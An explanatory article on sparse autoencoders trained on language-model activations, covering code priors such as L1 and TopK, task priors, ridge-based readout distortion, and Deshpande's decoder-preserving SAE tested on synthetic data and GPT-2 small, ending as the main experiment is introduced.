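# Sparse autoencoder objectives built on priors, and whether better reconstruction yields interpretable features

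## Sparse autoencoders and the two kinds of prior in their training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity with a few active entries from a very long list. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one thing a person can name, such as text in French or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. When this works, they can identify part of what the larger network represents, and sometimes change its behaviour by raising or lowering an entry's value.

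The standard training procedure requires the active entries to rebuild the original activity accurately and to be few in number, but it doesn't check whether the entries are nameable. Both requirements contain assumptions, called priors, about what matters in the activity and how the entries behave. Researchers have recently begun to change those assumptions deliberately.

### From neurons to directions

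A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Many image models do the same with patches of a picture.

Reading an activation one number at a time mostly fails in language models, even though in many layers each number is the output of one neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic because they respond to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic unit responds to only one. A concept here is a property of the input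 that a person can name and label.

The main alternative is to look for directions in the space of activations instead of single coordinates. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes this as f(x) = Az(x), where x is the input text, f(x) is the activation, the columns of A are the feature directions, and z(x) is a list of non-negative feature strengths, at most K of them nonzero. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store features this way.

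The most famous evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", but this evidence is uneven. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that one popular set of word vectors scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. The weak version is so loose that it is hard to refute. Most work on SAEs assumes some form of the hypothesis, and researchers still disagree about what a feature is supposed to be.

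If features are directions, a layer can hold more of them than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and they produced it in a toy network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them using a matrix, an offset and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, but when they were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, because an active feature also produces a weak signal for the features it overlaps with. But rare features seldom occur together, and the ReLU can filter out weak signals.

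Reading such a packed representation linearly takes more neurons than decoding it with an arbitrary algorithm. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider m features of which at most k are active at once. If any decoding algorithm is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons suffice. If a weighted sum of the neurons must recover each feature, the number needed grows roughly with k². In that case about k² log m neurons suffice, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, up to constants. Either way, the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons. Storing features as directions and being able to read them linearly are therefore different properties, although people often treat them as one.

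Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, since a single neuron's axis overlaps with many feature directions. But Bricken and colleagues still found polysemantic neurons in models trained with activity so sparse that superposition could not occur. The reason is that cross-entropy loss can favor such neurons. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Squared-error training does not necessarily have this bias, which was one reason to hope that a second network, trained on squared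 error, could separate the features.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, a long list of numbers whose entries are the latents. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

W is a matrix of encoder weights, and b and c are learned offsets. Each dᵢ is an atom, the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction, and the atoms together form the dictionary D. An SAE usually has more latents than inputs and keeps nearly all the latents at zero, whereas a classic autoencoder compresses by having fewer latents than inputs. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms, and closely studied one with 4,096.

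The basic training loss, averaged over activations, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. Finding the sparsest code exactly for a given dictionary is NP-hard, so the encoder approximates it in one pass. Bricken and colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage, because a slow iterative search might recover features that the language model, whose own layers also work in one pass, could not use.

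L1 is one of four common ways to keep the code sparse. Its penalty grows with the size of every active latent, so it shrinks useful latents along with useless ones. The coefficient λ controls the number of active latents only indirectly. TopK uses no L1 penalty and instead keeps the K largest latents of each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of K latents per token over a whole batch, so one token may use 50 latents and another 14. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

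Two numbers summarise how an SAE performs. L0 is the average number of nonzero latents per activation. NMSE, the normalised squared error, is the total squared error over a set of activations divided by their total squared length, so 0 is perfect and an SAE that always outputs zero scores 1. For example, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) encodes GPT-2 small activations of 768 numbers with 16,384 latents. With BatchTopK, 32 latents are active on average, about one in 500, while a TopK comparison keeps exactly 32 active for every token.

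### One activation by hand

For example, suppose a dictionary has three unit-length atoms in two dimensions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and all offsets are zero. The activation is x = (3, 5), whose squared length is 34.

The simplest encoder sets each latent to the overlap (dot product) between its atom and x, which gives 3, 5 and 5.8. If all three stay active, the reconstruction is (6.48, 9.64), about twice what it should be, because d₃ overlaps with the other two atoms and the sum counts the same content twice. A trained encoder has to learn weights and offsets that avoid this double counting. TopK with K = 1 avoids it crudely, by keeping only the largest latent, which is the third. The reconstruction is then 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), and the squared error is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36.

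A cleverer encoder could rebuild x exactly, and in more than one way:

| Code (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Reconstruction | Squared error | NMSE | L0 | Sum of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 5.8) | (3.48, 4.64) | 0.36 | 0.011 | 1 | 5.8 |
| (3, 5, 0) | (3, 5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| (0, 1, 5) | (3, 5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| (0, 0.72, 4.72) | (2.83, 4.50) | 0.28 | 0.008 | 2 | 5.44 |

The codes (3, 5, 0) and (0, 1, 5) have the same error and the same L0, but they decompose the activation differently. If the atoms stood for concepts, the two codes would describe the same token with different sets of concepts. Only the sum of the latents, which the L1 penalty uses, distinguishes them. The bottom row shows the code that minimises the whole L1 loss at λ = 1. It is (0, 1, 5) with both active latents shrunk towards zero, which makes the reconstruction less accurate.

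### The penalty as a prior on codes

Ties like this are normal when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, and Bayesian statistics explains what breaks them. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, looked for a sparse code for photographs of natural scenes by minimising squared error plus a sparseness cost. They trained 144 atoms on patches of 12 by 12 pixels. Most became small, oriented, edge-like patterns resembling the receptive fields of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Principal components analysis of such patches does not produce these patterns. Olshausen and Field also briefly give the Bayesian interpretation of the cost, which they credit George Harpur with pointing out. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they then examined dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, where a sparse code uses only the atoms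 a given input needs.

Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, spells out the steps. Suppose each activation arose in two stages: some process drew a code z from a distribution p(z), and then the atoms, weighted by that code, added up to the activation together with some noise. In symbols (leaving out the offset), x = Dz + noise. Let the noise be Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction. The probability of x given z is then proportional to exp(−‖x − Dz‖²/2σ²), and taking the negative logarithm gives

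−log p(x | z) = ‖x − Dz‖²/2σ² + constant.

Squared error is therefore a negative log-likelihood under Gaussian noise, apart from scale. Next, suppose the latents are independent and each follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian: p(zᵢ) is proportional to exp(−β|zᵢ|). Then

−log p(z) = β(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|) + constant.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the activation is proportional to p(x | z) times p(z), so the most probable code is the one that minimises the sum of the two negative logarithms. Multiplying that sum by 2σ² and dropping the constants leaves

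‖x − Dz‖² + 2σ²β(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|),

which is the L1 loss with λ = 2σ²β. Statisticians call the minimiser the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. A large λ can express a belief that activations are noisy or a belief that latents sit close to zero, and the loss alone does not distinguish the two. Since the latents of an ordinary SAE are never negative, the distribution in question is really the positive half of a Laplace, an exponential distribution.

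The equivalence is standard, and both *Bayesian and L1 Approaches to Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (2011) and *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (Damm, 2023) link the Laplace prior to the L1 objective. Other penalties correspond to other priors. Olshausen and Field also tried log(1 + z²), which corresponds to a Cauchy distribution, and got similar results on images. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to SAEs and treats hard sparsity constraints as a further factor in the prior. On that reading, TopK gives zero probability to any code with more than K active latents and treats all other codes alike. With K = 2, for example, it favors neither (3, 5, 0) nor (0, 1, 5).

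Under the Bayesian reading, learning the dictionary properly would mean averaging over every code that might have produced each activation. Olshausen notes that this is intractable, and that the algorithm uses only the most probable code. As a result, atoms would grow without bound, because doubling every atom and halving every latent cuts the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The usual remedy is to fix each atom's length at one. An SAE's encoder also only approximates the most probable code. The Bayesian derivation makes explicit the assumptions about activations behind the loss, but it doesn't show that those assumptions are true.

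### Code priors and task priors

The code prior p(z) is the probability distribution over codes that the sparsity penalty or the architecture assumes. Independent Laplace latents are one example. Summing the loss over tokens also assumes that the codes of different tokens are independent.

A task prior concerns the reconstruction half of the loss. Under Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, the loss penalizes errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction. But errors in some directions may well matter more to someone who wants to predict something from the activation. In the example above, the one-latent code has an NMSE of only about 1%. A linear predictor that reads along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gets 5.8 from both the original activation and the reconstruction, but one that reads along (−0.8, 0.6) gets 0.6 from the original and exactly 0 from the reconstruction.

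A linear predictor of this kind, fitted to activations or to their reconstructions, is a readout. Deshpande defines a task prior as a weighting over prediction targets, which determines how much each readout counts when the SAE has to lose something. In mathematical form it is the average of yyᵀ over a distribution of target vectors y, where y lists the value to be predicted for each activation in a batch. The weighting can treat all targets equally or favour a chosen family of them. The word "prior" is looser here than in Bayes' rule, since a task prior describes what the researcher cares about and makes no claim about how activations arise. (Deshpande's measure of damage, readout distortion, also refits the readout to the reconstructions, where the example above kept it fixed.)

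A researcher can vary the two priors separately, either by keeping TopK and changing which readouts the SAE must preserve, or by keeping plain squared error and changing how the latents behave. The priors also affect interpretability differently, because a code prior acts directly on how an activation is divided into latents, while a task prior acts on what the reconstruction retains and may not determine which latents represent it.

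### Detecting a concept from a few latents

When the target is a label for a concept, the readout is a linear probe. Garg and colleagues define one as a vector b whose dot product with the activation estimates the feature's value, and they count the feature as recovered if the estimate is within a small tolerance ε of that value on every input considered. In practice, researchers fit probes by regression on labelled examples and test them on new ones. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of label. Lee and colleagues recount that, in a model trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for white against black pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%.

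A common metric for probes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random example with the concept gets a higher probe score than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The metric doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

A probe can also read an SAE's latents instead of the raw activation. If it reads all of them, it mainly tests whether they preserve the information, and SAEs offer little advantage on that test. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE latents did not beat classifiers built on the activations of the same model, Gemma-2-9B. This is unsurprising, since the latents are computed from the activation and cannot add information about the input. The argument for SAEs is that their latents can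 be named. To name one, a researcher or a language model looks at the texts that activate it strongly, proposes a description, and checks the description against other texts.

A k-latent probe gets closer to this. It can use only k latents, typically one, two or five, chosen for how well they detect the concept. If one latent is enough for a high AUROC, the dictionary has something close to a dedicated detector, but if the probe needs hundreds, the concept is present but spread across many latents. Concept concentration is how well a few latents suffice. It is only a partial proxy for nameability, because a latent that fires on both French text and cooking recipes will look like a clean French detector if the test set contains no recipes.

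L0 and NMSE, by contrast, need no labels and no judgement about meaning. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, observe that standard evaluation measures accuracy and sparsity and leaves interpretability implicit. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. A researcher can therefore show fairly easily that a new objective preserves more of the information in the activations, but finding out whether the latents have become easier to name as a result is much harder.

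## Measuring which linear readouts survive compression

NMSE measures how much of the activations an SAE loses, but not which predictions get worse. Deshpande's readout distortion measures how far apart the predictions of two readouts are when both are fitted for the same target, one to the original activations and the other to the reconstructions. Linear algebra makes it possible to compute this for every target at once.

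### The ridge prediction operator

Stack n activations as the rows of a matrix X, and their reconstructions as the rows of X̂. A target y is a list of n numbers, one per activation. It might be 1 for each token in a French passage and 0 for every other token. A readout with weights w predicts Xw, and ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

‖y − Xw‖²/n + λ‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights. (This λ has nothing to do with the coefficient of the L1 penalty.) The best weights are (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, so the predictions are K_X y, with

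K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

This n-by-n matrix, the ridge prediction operator, turns any list of target values into the predictions of the best ridge readout. From right to left in the formula, Xᵀ measures how strongly each activation coordinate aligns with the target, the inverse corrects for overlap between coordinates and shrinks the weights, and X converts the weights into predictions. K_X does not depend on the target y, so one matrix describes every ridge readout of the batch. The predictions are for the same tokens used to fit the readout, so K_X does not measure accuracy on new text.

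*Ridge Regularization* (2020) uses the singular value decomposition to solve the regression for all values of λ at once, and the decomposition also shows how the penalty acts. It splits X into patterns across the tokens, each with a strength σ. Ridge regression multiplies the part of the target that follows a given pattern by σ²/(σ² + nλ). That part keeps 90% of its size when σ² = 9nλ, but only 10% when σ² = nλ/9. Information in weakly varying directions therefore contributes little to the predictions, so losing it adds little to the distortion, even if some concept depends on it.

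### From one target to an average

For a single target, the distortion is the squared distance between the two lists of predictions:

‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖² = yᵀMy, where M = (K_X − K_X̂)².

M is another n-by-n matrix. Its i-th diagonal entry is the distortion of a target that equals 1 on token i and 0 elsewhere. The off-diagonal entries determine whether changes reinforce or cancel each other when a target involves several tokens. Computing a single distortion value from M requires choosing a target, and often each of two SAEs preserves some targets better than the other does. This happens when the difference between their matrices, M₁ − M₂, has both positive and negative eigenvalues.

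A task prior settles the matter by averaging over targets. The average distortion is

E[yᵀMy] = tr(MΣ_y), with Σ_y = E[yyᵀ],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ_y is the second moment of the targets: its entry for tokens i and j is the average product of the target's values on those two tokens. Nothing else about the distribution of targets affects the result. A researcher who cares about one target only can set Σ_y = yyᵀ, and the average is then simply that target's distortion. Deshpande proves that whenever M₁ − M₂ has eigenvalues of both signs, some task prior favors the first SAE and another favors the second.

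In the language-model experiments, Deshpande uses the isotropic prior, Σ_y = I, which needs no labels and makes the average equal to the sum of the squared entries of K_X − K_X̂. But under this prior a target's values on different tokens are uncorrelated, so a typical target looks like random noise, whereas a real concept usually applies to many similar tokens.

A low average also limits the distortion of individual targets. If Σ_y is diagonal and gives token i the weight ω, the distortion of the target that picks out token i is at most the average divided by ω. This bound does not apply to targets with zero weight.

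### Equal errors, different readouts

Deshpande uses a two-dimensional example to prove that squared error and sparsity do not determine which readouts survive. The batch contains two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so X is the identity matrix. The dictionary's two atoms are the same vectors. With λ = 0.5 and n = 2, nλ equals 1.

Reconstruction A lengthens the first activation to (1.5, 0) and reproduces the second exactly. Reconstruction B reproduces the first exactly and changes the second to (0, 1.5). Both use one latent per activation.

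For the original activations, K_X = I(I + I)⁻¹I = ½I, so every prediction is half the target value. For reconstruction A, the first diagonal entry of the operator rises to 1.5²/(1.5² + 1) = 2.25/3.25, or about 0.692, and the second stays at 0.5. For the target (1, 0), which is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second, the first token's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.692, a squared change of about 0.037. The predictions for the target (0, 1) do not change. For reconstruction B, the results for the two targets are swapped.

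| | Reconstruction A | Reconstruction B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed activations | (1.5, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) |
| Total squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L0 | 1 | 1 |
| Distortion of target (1, 0) | 0.037 | 0 |
| Distortion of target (0, 1) | 0 | 0.037 |
| Average distortion with Σ_y = I | 0.037 | 0.037 |

(The average is 0.037 and not half of that because targets with Σ_y = I have a mean squared length of 2. Four equally likely targets, (±1, ±1), would give this prior, and each has a distortion of 0.037.)

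Neither the isotropic prior nor squared error can separate A from B. A prior that weights the first token by 1.5 and the second by 0.5 does, with average distortions of about 0.055 for A and 0.018 for B.

Distortion counts any departure from the original predictions, including one that improves the fit. In the example, reconstruction A moves the prediction for the first token closer to its true value of 1, and distortion still counts that change.

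### Why squared error has to stay

Some algebra puts the ridge operator in another form:

K_X = XXᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹.

K_X depends on the activations only through XXᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between pairs of activations. Rotating or reflecting the whole activation space preserves every dot product, so it leaves K_X unchanged. Deshpande also proves that if the prior gives some weight to every direction in which a target can point, the average distortion is zero only when X̂ = XQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection. If the prior ignores some targets, other changes also give zero average distortion.

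For example, rotating the two activations above by 90 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0). The distortion is zero, but the total squared error is 4 and the NMSE is 2, twice that of an SAE that always outputs zero. Deshpande computes the measure on groups of 128 tokens, so in principle the rotation could differ from group to group.

Such a reconstruction would be useless for interpreting the network, because its atoms would no longer be directions in the network's own activation space and the later layers would receive their input in the wrong coordinates. This is why Deshpande's training loss keeps squared error and adds a distortion term.

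Squared error does provide some control over distortion. Let s and ŝ be the largest singular values of X and X̂. With the isotropic prior,

√distortion ≤ (s + ŝ) × √(squared error) / nλ.

A small reconstruction error limits distortion because it can change the dot products only a little, and the ridge penalty limits how strongly the operator responds to that change. But this bound can be loose. For reconstruction A, it is (1 + 1.5) × 0.5 / 1 = 1.25, while the actual distortion is 0.19. Two SAEs with the same modest error can therefore differ substantially in distortion. Low distortion does not guarantee a small reconstruction error, as the rotation shows.

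### The choice of λ

The bound also gets weaker as λ shrinks, and at very small λ the measure stops being informative. A group of 128 tokens from GPT-2 small gives 128 activations with 768 coordinates each, so without a penalty, a linear readout can normally fit any 128 target values exactly, even values unrelated to the text. As λ approaches zero, K_X approaches the identity matrix, and so does K_X̂ if the reconstructions are also linearly independent. Their difference then vanishes however poor the reconstructions are. In the example, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.005 cuts the distortion from 0.037 to about 0.00003, although the squared error is still 0.25.

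Deshpande avoids this by fixing the effective degrees of freedom. *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations* (2024) defines this quantity for ridge regression as the trace of the prediction operator, which equals the sum of the factors σ²/(σ² + nλ). It is roughly the number of independent patterns the readout can follow. Deshpande sets λ so that the trace is a quarter of the number of tokens, or 32 for a group of 128. Changing λ or the group size changes the operator, so distortion figures are comparable only when both match.

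Deshpande reports the total distortion over all groups divided by the sum of the squared entries of K_X. As with NMSE, a score of 0 means no change, and an SAE that always outputs zero has a score of 1. Both reconstructions in the example score about 0.07.

### Origins in the comparison of networks

The mathematics comes from research on comparing trained networks. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) treats two representations of the same inputs as similar if they are equally useful for linear prediction. It defines the GULP distance as the largest difference between their ridge predictions over all targets up to a fixed size. The paper's formula, however, sums the squared differences over a complete set of perpendicular targets. This sum is generally larger than the worst case, and the two are equal only when a single target direction accounts for the whole difference.

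Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derived the same formula as an average over targets. They showed that when the targets' second-moment matrix, the counterpart of Σ_y, is the identity, the average squared difference between two networks' readouts equals the squared distance between their prediction operators. Other popular similarity scores, including centered kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), fit the same scheme with different penalties on the readout's weights. Harvey and colleagues also sketch an alternative to noise-like targets, in which similar inputs tend to have similar target values.

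They then asked how similar two representations must be if their readouts differ only slightly. If some rotation brings the representations close after a rescaling that depends on the penalty, their readouts must also be close on average. But the reverse can fail when the difference between the operators is spread over many dimensions. So an SAE with low but nonzero distortion need not produce anything near a rotated copy of the activations.

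Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that GULP has the same rotation property as Deshpande's measure for every λ above zero. At λ = 0, GULP reduces to a distance based on CCA, which is zero for any two representations related by an invertible linear map. Under that distance, an SAE could shrink one direction of activation space a thousandfold and still have a distance of zero from the original activations.

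They also tested whether the distance predicts how much the readouts' predictions differ on new data. They took 37 image networks, gave 5,000 images random labels, fitted a ridge readout to each network and compared the predictions on 3,000 other images. Across the 666 pairs of networks, the distance with the same λ as the readouts ranked the differences more accurately than CKA or CCA did. In preliminary experiments with logistic regression, it failed to predict the differences. This matters for interpretability because researchers often use logistic regression to probe for yes-or-no concepts.

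All of this work compares representations after training is finished. Deshpande applies the comparison to a network's activations and an SAE's reconstructions of them, and training the SAE can reduce the distance between the two.

### The fixed network and the latents

Logistic regression is still a fairly simple predictor, and the choice of predictor can affect which information appears to survive compression. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines similarity relative to a family of allowed predictors, and shows that representations can differ for a restricted family but be equivalent for a more flexible one. A nonlinear method might still recover a target from a reconstruction when a ridge readout no longer can. An SAE could also keep distortion low but lose fine detail that a nonlinear method would have amplified.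 The restriction to linear readouts makes no difference only when distortion is zero and the prior covers every target, since a rotation preserves nonlinear information too.

Refitting is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what the network itself does, because the layers after the SAE have fixed weights and can't adjust to the reconstruction. In the 90-degree example, a fixed readout of the first coordinate gets 1 and 0 from the original activations but 0 and −1 from the rotated ones, while a refitted readout makes the same predictions as before. Keeping squared error in the loss discourages such changes but does not guarantee that the later layers will behave the same way, and Deshpande tests their behavior separately.

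K_X̂ depends only on the reconstructions, so the measure does not depend on which latents produced them. Swapping one code for another with the same reconstruction, such as (3, 5, 0) for (0, 1, 5) in the earlier worked example, changes which latents are active but cannot change the distortion of any target under any task prior.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, found a similar gap in networks trained to classify handwritten digits. They added a loss term that pulled together hidden neurons with the same preferred digit, and compared the results with ordinary networks over 20 random seeds. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, and the average CKA score relative to the ordinary networks was 0.976 with or without the extra term. A measure of how similarly the neurons were organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502. Neurons that had responded in a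 graded way to several digits now responded sharply to one. The extra term therefore made individual neurons much more selective, as researchers hope SAE latents will be, without changing the readout-based CKA score. However, these were neurons and not SAE latents, and CKA penalises readout weights differently from ridge regression.

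## Training a sparse autoencoder to preserve chosen readouts

Deshpande's decoder-preserving sparse autoencoder (DPSAE) makes readout distortion part of the training loss. It has the same encoder, dictionary and sparsity rule as an ordinary SAE, but its loss is

reconstruction error + γ × relative readout distortion.

In the name, "decoder" means the readouts a researcher might fit to the activations, not the half of the SAE that holds the atoms.

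### The loss term by term

The reconstruction error is the usual squared distance, which discourages the rotations that leave distortion unchanged. In the main experiments, BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

The distortion term compares K_X, the ridge prediction operator of the original activations, with K_X̂, the operator of the reconstructions. Squared error is computed separately for each token, but K_X̂ depends on all the reconstructions in a group, so the best adjustment to one token's reconstruction depends on the other tokens. The coefficient γ sets the weight on distortion relative to reconstruction error, and at γ = 0 a DPSAE is an ordinary SAE.

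Deshpande uses random targets to estimate the distortion during training. Each batch contains groups of 128 activations, and each target y is a vector of 128 Gaussian random numbers, rescaled to have norm √128. For every target, the program computes ridge predictions from the original activations and from the reconstructions, then squares the distance between them. It sums these squared distances over all targets and groups and divides the total by the summed squared norms of the original predictions. For these targets, the average of yyᵀ is the identity matrix, so the average squared distance equals the distortion under the isotropic prior. With a structured prior, the targets come from the family of tasks that the researcher wants to protect.

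Reconstruction A from the previous section changed the prediction for the first token by 0.192 times the target's value there and left the second token's prediction unchanged. A random target of length √2 at angle θ has the value √2 cos θ on the first token, so the squared distance for that target is 0.074 cos² θ. This estimate ranges from 0 to 0.074 depending on the angle, and it averages 0.037, which is the exact distortion.

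The noise in the estimate depends on the number of targets. With 16 targets for a group of 128 tokens, Deshpande's formula gives a standard error of about 5% if the change in predictions is spread evenly over 32 directions, but 35% if it lies in a single direction. The gradients used in training are noisier. When Deshpande averaged the gradients from 256 separate sets of 16 targets, the average still differed from the exact gradient by about 14%. Since such errors shrink with the square root of the number of sets, the error from a single set should be roughly twice as large as the gradient itself. Any one step is therefore a poor guide to reducing distortion, and the useful part of the gradients has to accumulate over the roughly 49,000 steps of a full training run.

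The extra term raises the median time per optimization step from 6.49 to 7.88 milliseconds (21.3%) and peak memory by about half a percent. These timings use stored activations. Generating the activations with the language model takes the same time for both kinds of SAE, so the relative increase in total time is smaller.

### Which directions a limited budget keeps

To find out what the distortion term favors, Deshpande analyzes a simpler problem that limits the rank of the reconstructions instead of the number of active latents per token. All the reconstructions must then lie in a space of at most r dimensions. The singular value decomposition splits the activations into perpendicular directions, each with a variance σ² (here summed over the batch). Dropping a direction adds σ² to the squared error, so keeping the r directions with the most variance minimizes the error, as in principal component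 analysis (PCA).

Under the isotropic prior, dropping a direction instead adds q² to the squared distance between K_X and K_X̂, where q = σ²/(σ² + nλ) is the factor by which ridge regression shrinks the matching part of a target. The factors q are the eigenvalues of K_X, and if the reconstructions have rank at most r, so does K_X̂. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest matrix of rank r to K_X keeps its r largest eigenvalues, and its squared distance from K_X is the sum of the squares of the others. Keeping only the r strongest directions of the activations achieves this distance.

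With nλ = 1, the two costs compare as follows:

| Variance σ² | Cost under squared error | q | Cost under distortion (q²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 900 | 900 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The distortion from dropping a direction levels off at 1 as the direction's variance grows. Raising the variance from 9 to 900 multiplies the squared error from dropping the direction by 100, but the distortion by only 1.2. For weak directions, distortion falls faster than variance, so lowering the variance from 1 to 0.1 cuts the distortion thirtyfold. Compared with squared error, distortion therefore narrows the gap between strong and moderate directions, but it doesn't favor weak directions in general, because it gives almost no weight to those with a variance far below nλ.

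The variance in real activations can be uneven enough for the levelling-off to matter. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that about 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer lies along a single direction, because a few activations are enormous. Their SAEs explained 99.6% of the total variance but left about 14% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Under squared error, the dominant direction would account for 97% of the total loss. Under distortion, with Deshpande's setting of 32 effective degrees of freedom for 128 tokens, no single direction can account for more than an eighth of the total.

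Despite this levelling off, q still rises with σ², so the isotropic prior ranks directions exactly as PCA does. Under a rank limit, the PCA solution therefore minimizes both squared error and distortion, so adding the distortion term has no benefit.

A structured prior can change which directions are kept first. If it gives weight ω to targets that follow a direction's pattern across the tokens, the loss from dropping that direction is ωq², where q is the direction's score. For two directions with variances 9 and 1, the squared scores are 0.81 and 0.25. If there is room for only one, the best solution keeps the weaker direction only if its weight is more than 0.81/0.25 = 3.24 times the other's. With weights of 1 for the stronger direction and 4 for the weaker, for example, the losses from dropping them are 0.81 and 1, so the weaker one is kept. A researcher can use such a prior to protect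 a weak signal that PCA would discard, but has to name the tasks that depend on it.

This ordering need not hold for a real SAE. With 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, an SAE's reconstructions can span the whole space, so it doesn't have to drop the same direction for every token. The limit is on how many atoms it uses per token, and it can use different atoms for each one. A weak direction may need no extra atoms if an already active atom contains it, while a strong one may need several of its own. Atoms also overlap, latents cannot be negative, and the encoder only approximates the best code. The result for structured priors also assumes that the prior's patterns line up with those of the activations, and there is no reason to expect this in real tasks.

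### Tests on synthetic data

Deshpande checked how far sparse codes depart from the rank theory by training TopK SAEs on synthetic data made from overlapping atoms. With the isotropic prior, the DPSAE had lower distortion than a paired ordinary SAE in all ten seeds. The median reduction was 15.5% (range 8.9% to 21.7%). No reduction would have been possible under a rank limit, so the distortion term can make a difference when codes are sparse. But the median NMSE rose by 12.4%, and the experiment did not show that the DPSAE had recovered any particular set of weak directions.

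The test of a structured prior used a family of tasks declared before training. The evaluation targets were new combinations of those tasks, so the SAE could not succeed by protecting only the targets used in training. Over ten seeds, distortion on the protected tasks was 25.3% lower than with ordinary SAEs. This is good evidence that a researcher can direct an SAE's capacity towards a chosen family of linear readouts, at least when the family is known exactly and the data are sparse by construction.

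This result is weaker evidence for the theory that motivated the test. Deshpande varied the task weight from a quarter to four times the value at which the two-direction calculation would switch from one direction to the other. If the SAE behaved in the same way, protection should have appeared somewhere in that range. Instead, the median reduction stayed between 23.9% and 26.6%, with no crossover or steady trend. The prior clearly had an effect, but changing its weight within this range did not control the size of that effect, and a researcher could not have used the rank calculation to choose a weight.

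### The test on GPT-2 small

The main language-model experiment uses activations from after block 8 of GPT-2 small on text from FineWeb, a web corpus. It uses an isotropic prior and SAEs with 16,384 latents, of which an average of 32 are active per token.

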